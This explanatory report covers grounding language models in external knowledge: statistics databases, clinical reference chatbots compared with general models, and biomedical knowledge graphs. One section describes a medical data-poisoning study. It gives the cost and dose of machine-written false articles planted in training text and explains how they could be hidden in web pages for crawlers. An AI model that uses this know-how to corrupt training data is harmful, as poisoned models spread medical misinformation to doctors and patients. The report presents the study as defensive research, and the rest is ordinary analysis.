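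| | Smaller model (7 billion weights) | Larger model (27 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures checked | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons figure accurate | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure accurate | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both accurate | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The improvement is large, but the baseline it is measured against is probably too low. The researchers observed that training for RIG seemed to make the models produce more statistics, so the models' own figures may be less accurate than those Gemma would have given without that training.

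The paper proposes showing the stored figure beside the model's number so that the user can compare them, whereas Chen and Ramaswami describe the software replacing the model's number automatically. For the larger model, the percentages imply that automatic replacement would have corrected 56 figures and made 8 correct ones wrong. Showing both numbers would give a user some chance of noticing those eight errors.

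About four in ten Data Commons figures were not accurate answers, mostly because of the lookup. In 26.5% of cases for the smaller model and 21.1% for the larger one, the software returned data related to the query but not the data requested, often because Data Commons lacked the right figure. In another 7%, the model's query described the number badly. The researchers didn't count wrong variables, places and years separately. All three errors are easy to miss. *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of test questions on World Bank reports, points out that a nearby figure for the wrong year or country can look plausible. A footnote to an official source probably makes such a figure look even more plausible.

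Most of the models' queries got no figure from Data Commons. Radhakrishnan and colleagues state that only 23% to 24% got one, though the counts in their tables suggest 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The most common reason was that Data Commons didn't have the dataset, which happened for 30% of the smaller model's queries and 37% of the larger model's. The retrieval-augmented version had the same problem. It used figures from Data Commons in only 24 of its 101 answers when a 9-billion-parameter model wrote the queries, and in 29 when a 27-billion-parameter model did.

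When the retrieval-augmented version used the data, about 99% of its figures were accurate. Without the data, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave only 28 statistics across all the questions, and 39% of them were accurate. However, the checkers compared the grounded figures with the tables the system had fetched, so a figure copied correctly from a table on the wrong subject would count as accurate.

Conclusions drawn from the figures were much less reliable. The checkers accepted 72% of them with the smaller query-writing model and 76% with the larger. Some of the rejected conclusions were false, such as a top-five list that omitted a country. Others went beyond the data, such as one that inferred from a median age of 35 that there were many young professionals and families.

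Raters who knew nothing about Data Commons preferred RIG's answers to the original model's in 62% of cases for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. When the retrieval-augmented answers used Data Commons figures, raters preferred them in 92% to 100% of cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspected that people simply favour answers with statistics. Many of the RIG figures were inaccurate, so training a model on these preferences might teach it to add footnoted numbers whether or not they were right.

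### From trained models to general tools

DataGemma is now mainly of historical interest. In *DataGemma*, Ramaswami and Manyika (2024) planned to build its methods into later Gemma and Gemini models, but Google DeepMind's product page still describes the versions based on Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In September 2025 Google opened an MCP server for Data Commons, which doesn't need a specially trained model. Its first user was the ONE Campaign, which advocates for investment in Africa. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) describes the agent the campaign built to search tens of millions of figures on health funding, for example to find the countries most exposed to cuts in foreign aid.

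At first, developers had to run the server themselves, which some high-security workplaces didn't allow. Google began hosting it for free in February 2026 (Moscoe, 2026, *Access public data insights faster*). Data Commons' *Query data interactively with an AI agent* lists six tools for finding variables, checking their sources and dates, and fetching figures. For the question about renewables, an agent could look through the available variables, reject those that measure only electricity, and check how recent the data is before using it. In DataGemma, separate software chose the variable without showing the model the alternatives, so the new design should return fewer figures on the wrong subject. However, Google gave no accuracy results in its two launch announcements, and it tells users in its documentation to double-check the answers.

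At the International Monetary Fund, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on official statistics. In *StatGPT*, they asked ChatGPT for recent growth rates in the G7 countries from the Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook*. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time when the researchers repeated the request in one conversation and 17% when they used separate conversations. Loading the publication itself into ChatGPT didn't help, with 14% of answers correct, though that part of the test used only five prompts. The Fund's own system, also called StatGPT, has the model write a query to a statistical agency's database. Tebrake and colleagues state that it returns the exact published figure "every time".

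A model can retrieve an exact figure that doesn't answer the question. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to fetch and process data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The model attempted each of the 30 tasks three times under each condition. When it was given only the question and the name of the dataset, 27.8% of its answers were fully correct. Adding a description of the dataset's codes and units raised this to 51.1% and reduced the number of answers based on the wrong part of the data from 39 to 4 out of 90. Allowing up to two more attempts when a program failed raised accuracy to 76.7%, whether or not the model was told what had gone wrong.

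Even in the best condition, about a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without warning. Most of these errors involved units or the layout of the result, such as using percent instead of percentage points. The tasks were also easier than those an agent using Data Commons would face, because each one named the right dataset.

### When official figures arrive late, change or never appear

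Grounding a model in official statistics also makes its answers depend on the agencies that publish those statistics. For example, the household survey behind the US unemployment rate stopped during the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and nobody collected the October data afterwards, so there is no official unemployment rate for October 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that the bureau's public data service marks the gap with a dash and a footnote giving the reason, but that in CSV files, a common download format, the dash has no footnote.

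A good answer to a question about that month would explain why no figure exists. A system that falls back on the nearest available data, as DataGemma's lookup often did, might present September's rate as October's. A model might also average September and November and present the result as official. The bureau's 2025 average covers only 11 months, so it isn't strictly comparable with other years, and a table of yearly figures could easily omit that warning.

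The shutdown also delayed September's figures from 3 October to 20 November. During those weeks, a model that correctly looked up the current unemployment rate would have found August's rate, and only the attached date would have shown the user how old it was.

Revisions can leave two official figures for the same month. The bureau scheduled a revision for 6 March to incorporate new population data into its January 2026 household survey estimates. It planned to update its database but not to reissue the January news release. A model that retrieves the release and a model that queries the database could then give different answers, each with a valid citation. To resolve the difference, a user needs to know which version each model used and when the model retrieved it.

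Models that rely on memory do worse here. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that language models mix first-published economic figures with later revisions, so the number a model gives from memory may match neither.

Agencies can't always fill a gap in their data or tell users how to handle it. After the shutdown, firms could still supply their October payroll records, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't recover the missing consumer price data and said it had no specific guidance for users who needed the October figures. Politics can also affect what agencies publish. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a disappointing jobs report for July 2025. McEntarfer saw nothing suspicious in the missing October report and attributed it to the shutdown. Interruptions have lasted much longer in other countries.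 Guha and colleagues wrote in 2023 that India and Lebanon had greatly delayed or stopped their national censuses to avoid potential political problems, which left Data Commons without new census figures to import.

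## Clinical reference tools against general-purpose models

Many doctors already consult chatbots that answer from curated medical literature. The best known, OpenEvidence, has about 650,000 US physicians as users, roughly two-thirds of the country's total, according to company figures reported in Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). In June 2026, two research groups compared such tools with general-purpose models like GPT and Gemini and reached opposite conclusions.

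### What OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI draw on

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions by searching peer-reviewed articles, including text licensed from leading journals, and cites them in its answers. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*, notes that the tool also labels the strength of the evidence. It is free for verified clinicians in the United States and funded by advertising from drug and device companies.

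UpToDate, published by Wolters Kluwer, is an established reference work for doctors, with thousands of articles by medical experts. Aguilar (2025) reported in *Nagging questions about medical chatbots used by doctors* that UpToDate would add AI-generated answers in October 2025. An individual subscription that includes this feature, Expert AI, costs about $699 a year.

The two tools rely on different kinds of curation. Journal editors and peer reviewers decide what enters OpenEvidence's sources, but its software still has to weigh one trial against another for each question. In an UpToDate article, an expert has already done much of that weighing.

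The companies haven't published either system's architecture, underlying language model or training method, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Researchers who tested OpenEvidence in June 2026 could identify the version they tested only by date, because the company provides no version number. Doctors can open the articles an answer cites, but can't find out why the software selected them.

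### The study that favoured general-purpose models

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., *Nature Medicine*, 12 June 2026) compares the two clinical tools with three general-purpose models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models could search the web, so the study compares curated sources with the open web rather than grounded models with ungrounded ones.

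The researchers used three sets of questions:

- 500 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice test in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 prompts from HealthBench, a test made by OpenAI. Physicians wrote criteria for each prompt and gave each criterion a number of points. Language models then judge which criteria an answer meets.
- 100 queries that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone Health had typed into its private version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve scored each answer.

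For the clinicians' queries, the researchers also tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
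| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The MedQA scores are the least informative. Claude led OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, and the top scores leave little room for improvement. *From Small to Large* (2026) puts the best model it tested 7.7 points above the human experts' 87%. The questions are also public, so any of the models may have trained on the answers. OpenEvidence raised this objection loudly, though Kucharski notes in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year earlier. The comparison was also uneven because the researchers collected the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench between September and November 2025, and the general-purpose models' answers in February 2026.

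The gap is much larger on HealthBench, but the grading probably favours the general-purpose models. In the first version of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded every answer. A reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* objected that OpenAI had built the test, the grader and one of the top-scoring models. The researchers switched to a majority vote of three judges, but used the same three models they were testing as the judges.

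Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, have since measured how far models favour themselves when they judge medical answers. Eight models each ranked the same eight anonymous answers to a question, one of which was their own. They calculated the bias for each answer as

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. HealthBench judges assess separate criteria instead of ranking whole answers, so the bias there may be larger or smaller. In the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, each general-purpose model had one of the three votes on its own answers, while the clinical tools had no vote on theirs.

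The HealthBench scores also overstate the quality of the answers. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, reran part of the study and could get close to GPT-5.2's score of 88 only on an easier version of the test, which has few criteria and never deducts points. On the full version, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5, and even the ideal answers that come with the test scored about 47. This doesn't change which system came first, but a score of 88 out of 100 doesn't show that its advice is nearly perfect.

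The clinicians' queries provide the best evidence, as a reviewer insisted and Vishwanath and colleagues agreed. The queries were unpublished, so no model could have trained on them, and the researchers collected all the answers in the same month. The physicians often scored the same answer differently, usually by one point, but all twelve ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools overall. They flagged harmful or invented content about equally often in all the systems. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general-purpose models declined 1% to 3%. Declining may be sensible for a tool that answers from a fixed set of articles, but the doctor still has to look elsewhere.

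OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, with 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. The physicians' written comments cast some doubt on that, because 12 of the 33 about missing safety information concerned OpenEvidence, more than for any other system. This is weak evidence, since the comments were optional and the researchers categorized them afterwards.

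### Objections and replies

The reviewers also complained that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but had reached the general-purpose models through an API, a direct connection for software. Websites can add hidden instructions or shorten answers. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical tools offered no public API. They declined a suggestion to make all the answers equally long, because length and layout are part of what each tool gives a doctor. They accepted that they hadn't measured citation quality. That is a serious gap, since citations are a main reason to use a clinical reference tool.

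OpenEvidence called for a retraction and a public apology. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the claim and the response from Eric Oermann, the disputed paper's senior author, who stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. The accusation doesn't identify an error in the data, but the possible competing interest is still relevant because the disputed paper recommends that hospitals develop their own models.

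OpenEvidence and UpToDate also criticised the tests themselves. OpenEvidence cited a HealthBench answer that lost 20% for lacking a particular email header, and said the researchers hadn't explained how they selected the clinicians' queries. UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample queries, but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the selection favoured one kind of system.

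### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers whether they would run a new comparison (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). The group's lead author was Jean Feng, of the University of California, San Francisco. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June, a set the researchers named Real-POCQi, for "real-world point-of-care queries".

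OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the evaluation. Each saw questions from their own specialty, with two anonymous answers side by side, and chose the better answer on five dimensions. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search available to the general-purpose models. The researchers summarised the choices as a win difference:

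win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

Win difference runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins, and ties count as neither wins nor losses. On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude, −2.1% for Gemini and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on clinical utility, completeness, source quality and verifiability.

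Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. It gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was for source quality, but this figure deserves little weight. In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers with the citations removed and took a median of about two minutes per comparison, hardly enough to read two answers and look up what either relied on. They were probably judging how authoritative the text sounded. Other physicians saw the citations too, and their preferences were similar.

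OpenEvidence's part in the study is a larger concern. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although Feng and colleagues don't work for it and agreed the data collection plan with it. About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. The company's lead was smaller among those without one, which suggests that some users recognised or were used to its style. Feng and colleagues have published all the questions, answers and ratings, so others can at least examine them.

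### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 queries to NYU Langone's private GPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence |
| Graders | 12 physicians, not matched to questions by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Grading | Scored each answer separately | Chose between two answers |
| Dimensions | Correctness, completeness, safety, clarity | Accuracy, completeness, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
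| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Possible interests | A rival product, according to OpenEvidence | OpenEvidence ran and paid for the survey |

In each study, the questions came from people who had chosen to use the kind of system that won. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng's study were far longer. Doctors may well use different tools for different problems. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model.

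The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because OpenEvidence also won when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it was at least 14 points behind every general-purpose model on HealthBench questions. That study used a different sample of the questions and had AI judges, not physicians, grade the answers. OpenEvidence also had about nine months to improve between the studies. Newer general-purpose models don't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other.

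*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) also supports the clinical tools. Its test uses 100 cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice, plus 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm would follow from taking or omitting them. In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence but not UpToDate, gave advice that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases. The range for 20 general-purpose and medical language models was 8.9% to 24.6%.

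This result is harder to dismiss than Feng and colleagues' because no clinical tool's maker supplied the questions or ran the study, and a general-purpose model did the automatic grading. But it doesn't show that the curated sources caused the clinical tools' lead. Asking for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models and made the clinical tools slightly worse. Wu and colleagues suspect that the clinical tools already have careful hidden instructions of this kind. The clinical tools kept their lead under every version of the prompt, so instructions probably explain only part of it.

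None of the three studies followed patients, so they can't show which kind of system leads to better care.

### The same model with and without a graph

OpenEvidence and Gemini differ in what they search, their hidden instructions, their layout and perhaps their underlying model. A test of grounding has to compare the same model with and without the knowledge base. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru did this with PrimeKG, a public knowledge graph that links drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes. They work for Samyama, which makes the graph database used in the study, so they had a commercial interest in showing that graphs help.

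The main method works much like the systems that query Wikidata. GPT-4.1 writes each query in Cypher, a language for graph databases, and can revise it up to twice if it fails or returns nothing. The model under test then receives the question and the results and picks an answer.

They also tried a simpler method, which pastes the triples around the matching entries into the prompt. The table gives the percentage of MedQA questions each model answered correctly.

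| Model | Alone | With pasted triples | With graph queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

No score moved by more than 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error for samples of 150 to 200 questions. Eighty-two percent of the queries returned results, so a failure to find anything doesn't explain the small changes.

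The researchers then invented drugs, diseases and symptoms, put them in a graph, and asked four-option questions about them. On their own, the models scored 21% to 23%, about the same as guessing. With graph queries, they scored 99% to 100%, and GPT-4.1-nano did almost as well as GPT-5.2.

One test put textbook facts and invented facts into the same graph. On 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, every model scored 100% with or without the graph. On 80 invented facts, the graph raised the models' scores from 22–33% to 100%. A simple lookup program with no language model also scored 100% on both.

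The near-perfect scores on invented facts show that the pipeline works, but the test strongly favoured it. The researchers wrote the questions from the graph, so the graph always contained the answer in matching words. Because the facts were invented, nothing in the model's memory contradicted them. A hospital's records would have gaps, inconsistent names and outdated entries. The test also doesn't show that graphs are more accurate than ordinary documents. When the researchers put 40 invented facts in written passages instead, a model that simply read the right passage scored 100% too. The graph's advantage was efficiency, because a language model had to read each passage only once and could store the fact for later questions.

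### When grounding should help

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru propose a general rule from these results. Grounding improves an answer only if the model didn't learn the deciding fact in training and can't infer it from what it did learn. By this rule, PrimeKG doesn't help with MedQA because the models have already learned what it contains.

The MedQA results fit the rule only loosely. GPT-4.1-nano got 29% of the questions wrong, yet grounding it in PrimeKG didn't help. Perhaps the graph doesn't contain the deciding facts, or perhaps the model already had them and reasoned badly. Many MedQA questions describe a patient at length, and working out the diagnosis takes more than a list of the drugs that treat it. Grounding may help only when the model lacks a deciding fact, but even then the graph has to contain the fact, the query has to find it, and the model has to reason with it correctly.

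The second part of the rule, about inference, came from a test in which models had to pick the drug that treats a given condition. The correct answers were 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training, and the wrong options were other recent drugs. The researchers expected the models to be guessing, but the models got about 84% right without the graph.

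They could do this because drug names follow international conventions. A name ending in "-penem" belongs to a family of antibiotics, which suggests the drug treats an infection, and one ending in "-trelvir" suggests the drug is an antiviral. The models could also guess the use of some drugs whose names look uninformative. They matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome about 83% of the time, and navepegritide to achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, about half the time. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a drug for a rare blood cancer. The models got it right in one of 12 attempts without the graph, and answered correctly with it.

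These results support the idea that models can sometimes answer questions about recent facts. But the test covered only 13 drugs, and its multiple-choice format helped the models a lot. A model that has never encountered the name navepegritide can't produce it when a doctor asks what is new for achondroplasia, but it can pick the name from a list, partly by ruling out the others. The condition a drug treats is also the easiest thing to guess from its name, whereas the suffix doesn't indicate the dose or which other medicines a patient must avoid.

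The rule also has a logical weakness. If the only way to find out whether a model can recall or infer a fact is to test it, the rule nearly amounts to the claim that help is useful on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. To test the rule properly, someone would have to predict which facts a model can infer before seeing its answers. The rule is still useful in practice as a reason to spend money on private, recent or local records before paying to add textbook facts. That advice suits a company that sells graph databases, whereas the finding that a public graph didn't help is more credible because it goes against the company's interests.

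The rule also doesn't cover cases where the knowledge base makes an answer worse. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and gave them passages in which the correct answer had been changed. Models that had answered correctly without the passage switched to the wrong answer more than 60% of the time. They switched less often when the false value was very far from the correct one, and when they had been more confident in their first answer.

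Those were 2024 models, and current ones may resist better. The pattern is worrying for medicine because a model is more likely to accept a slightly wrong dose than an absurd one. Abbas and colleagues altered dates in retrieved passages and found the opposite failure, with some models still answering from memory. A model therefore has to choose correctly between the passage and its memory, and the tests with invented facts can't measure this because the models had no memory of those facts. Curation reduces the number of wrong passages, but software can still retrieve a correct passage about a different drug or group of patients.

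### Citations as explanations

Citations have some regulatory importance in the United States. Lazarus reports that in January 2026 the FDA gave clinical AI tools more freedom, as long as doctors can independently check the AI's reasoning. Citing sources is the most obvious way to let them do that.

OpenEvidence's citations do at least lead to real articles. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 prompts, examined all 4,979 citations it returned, and confirmed none as fabricated. They didn't test whether the cited articles support OpenEvidence's claims. It also returned about 33 citations per prompt on average, far more than a doctor can read between patients.

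The best-known measurement of source support in medicine is *SourceCheckup* (2025), by Wu and colleagues. Their system splits a model's answer into separate statements, downloads the sources that the model cites, and has a language model judge whether the sources support each statement. They tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported. Newer models and tools that search only medical literature may do better, but none of the 2026 comparisons of clinical tools measured source support.

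Even when sources support every claim in an answer, the answer can omit something important, such as a recommendation for a critical test. Wu and colleagues found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors in the NOHARM test. Checking the citations would not show a doctor what is missing.

A correct citation also doesn't necessarily show what produced the answer. In the mixed test by Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, the models correctly answered every question about the 24 textbook facts without the graph. If a model with the graph had cited the relevant triple, the citation would have been accurate and the source would have supported the answer, but the model would have given the same answer if the triple had been missing. Correct answers about the invented facts must have come from the graph, because the models had no other way to know them.

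A citation can justify an answer without showing whether the model's method is reliable. Suppose a model infers from the ending "-penem" that a new drug treats urinary infections, then cites the official label, which agrees. The doctor sees a true statement with a good source and has no reason to suspect a guess. But the model will infer the next drug's use in the same way, and that drug's name may be misleading.

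Justification is still very useful to a doctor, who mainly needs to know whether a recommendation is sound for a particular patient. A developer or regulator who wants to predict the system's behaviour needs to know what the answer depends on. One way to find out is to remove or alter the cited passage and ask the question again, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. Outside researchers can't easily do this with OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI, because they can't control which passages the model reads.

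## Checking medical answers against a biomedical knowledge graph

Unlike an OpenEvidence answer, an answer that a model writes from its weights has no source articles for a doctor to check, and it may repeat falsehoods from the training text. Software can compare the finished answer with a knowledge graph and warn the user about claims that have no match. The best-known test of this idea is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Eric Oermann led the team and was also senior author of the later study that favoured general-purpose models over clinical tools.

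### A cheap attack that benchmarks missed

*Data poisoning* means planting false material in the text that developers use to train a model. According to TechSpot's account of the experiment, the researchers started with The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, and chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mentioned at least one of these 60 topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, substituted them for 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields, and trained models on the altered copies. The models produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

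The researchers then reduced the dose. In the smallest version, false text about vaccines replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The 4.8% is an increase, while the 7% is a share of all answers, which means little without the error rate of a clean model.

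A real attacker would also have to get the articles into the training text. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, describes how someone could hide them, such as a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia, in a web page's code, where a crawler would collect them but readers wouldn't see them. The researchers altered the training text directly, so their results don't show how many such pages would survive a developer's filtering. They estimated from the smaller models that attacking the 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and less than $100.

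The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Few questions in a multiple-choice test such as MedQA cover any one poisoned subject, and the score doesn't reflect false claims a model makes in free-text answers. A high MedQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of misinformation. Better prompts and further training on example instructions didn't repair the poisoned models, so the researchers checked their output instead.

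Newer models still have this problem. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author of the research described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, says that models can still pass on false medical information and need built-in safeguards that check claims first.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The filter works in four steps.

1. Software finds the medical terms in the answer, such as the names of drugs and diseases.
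2. It matches each term to an entry in the graph and forms a triple from the terms and the relation between them.
3. It looks for that triple in the graph.
4. If there is no match, it flags the passage as possible misinformation.

The three sentences below are illustrations, not cases from the PrimeKG study. The third uses navepegritide, one of the drugs approved in 2026 that appeared in the study, and assumes a graph from 2025.

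| Sentence in the answer | Triple | In the graph? | Result | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes." | (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) | Yes | Passes | Yes |
| "Metformin treats measles." | (metformin, treats, measles) | No | Flagged | No |
| "Navepegritide treats achondroplasia." | (navepegritide, treats, achondroplasia) | No | Flagged | Yes |

The filter cannot distinguish the falsehood about measles from the new finding about achondroplasia, because a graph of treatments mostly lists what works and rarely what doesn't. The diabetes triple does not contradict the measles claim either, since one drug can treat several diseases. To refute a claim, a graph needs either a stored negative, such as a record that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy, or a relation that allows only one value, such as a date of birth. Without one of these, a claim with no matching triple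 is *unsupported* but not necessarily false.

In the researchers' test, the filter flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages. Medical researchers call this share *sensitivity*, and computer scientists call it *recall*. *Precision* is the share of flagged passages that were harmful, and *F1*, the score used for the Wikidata queries, combines precision and recall.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives an F1 of 85.7% and a precision of 81.3%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since an F1 of 85.7% with a recall of 91.9% implies a precision of 80.3%. At either precision, about one flag in five fell on a harmless passage.

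That share would be much larger in ordinary use, where harmful answers are rarer. If half the passages in the test were harmful, a precision of 80% means the filter flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model gave harmful advice in one answer out of 100, the same filter would flag about nine harmful answers and 220 harmless ones in every 1,000, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it. The real figures depend on the mix of passages and subjects, but a filter for rare errors needs a very low rate of false alarms.

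Some dangerous claims would also pass. "Take 50 grams of metformin a day for type 2 diabetes" recommends a dangerous overdose, but it would match a triple linking the drug to the disease because that triple doesn't include the dose. If the software checks only whether two terms are connected, it could also use a triple recording that two drugs interact to approve a sentence that calls them safe together.

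The filter still has practical advantages. NYU Langone describes it as fast enough to screen answers almost as the model writes them, on consumer hardware and with any model. Users can also see which triple was missing. Because the software inspects only the answer, it doesn't matter where a false claim came from. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends testing models against biomedical knowledge bases, but warns that for systems that retrieve documents, hidden instructions in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. The filter might also catch false medical claims caused by such instructions, though the reported 91.9% applies only to poisoned models.

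### Why true claims fail to match

Wording, as well as new discoveries, can cause a missing match. In *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification* (2025), ChatGPT listed facts about diseases, and software looked up the terms in biomedical ontologies. The software identified only 49% to 61% of the symptom terms, because ChatGPT described symptoms informally and at length, while the ontologies use formal names. Claims with unidentified terms are never compared with the graph.

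*Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) sorted the failures by cause. The researchers extracted triples from 20 passages of model reasoning about a form of lung cancer and tried to align them with a knowledge base. Of the triples they couldn't align, about 61% contained something with no identifier, such as a cell line, a laboratory method or a recently named gene. Another 24% contained a compound phrase such as "loss of ERK phosphorylation", and 15% contained a measurement or other experimental quantity. None of these causes depends on whether the claim is true. The sample is small and deliberately technical, so a patient's question about blood pressure tablets would probably produce fewer failures. But the claims a graph can't hold are concentrated in current research, where doctors most need to check answers.

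A developer can avoid the gaps in a stored graph by comparing the answer with a document. In *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection*, Landes, Herur and colleagues (2026) convert a reference text and an answer into two graphs of their meaning, link similar parts, and train a small neural network to recognise unsupported answers from the pattern of links. They report better results than GPT-4o on four test sets, two of them medical, although two of the four had little more than 100 examples for training and testing combined. Somebody must supply the right document, and the method checks whether that document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

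### Sending uncertain claims to experts

*GRACE* (Yi, Minot and Lee, September 2026) keeps the unmatched claims and has experts judge some of them. It first asks a model the same question several times and splits the answers into single claims. Earlier methods treated a claim as more reliable if it appeared in many of the answers, but that fails when the model repeats the same falsehood every time, as a poisoned model might.

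GRACE therefore adds trusted documents to the comparison. It builds a network that links each claim to the answers and documents that support it. Links to trusted documents get the most weight, and contradictions get the least. Claims with short, strong paths to the rest of the network score highly. GRACE labels a claim *grounded* if trusted evidence supports it, *refuted* if that evidence contradicts it, and *boundary* if the evidence doesn't settle it. The sentence about navepegritide would ideally be a boundary claim.

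Experts have limited time, so GRACE sends them a boundary claim only if

priority × (1 − confidence) > cost of review

A claim's confidence comes from its score in the network. Claims get higher priority if they connect many other unsettled claims or are far from existing evidence. If an expert confirms a claim, it joins the trusted evidence and can settle others in the next round. However, the cost assigned to checking a claim also rises as its meaning gets further from the nearest trusted source, so a completely new finding may be important but look too expensive to check.

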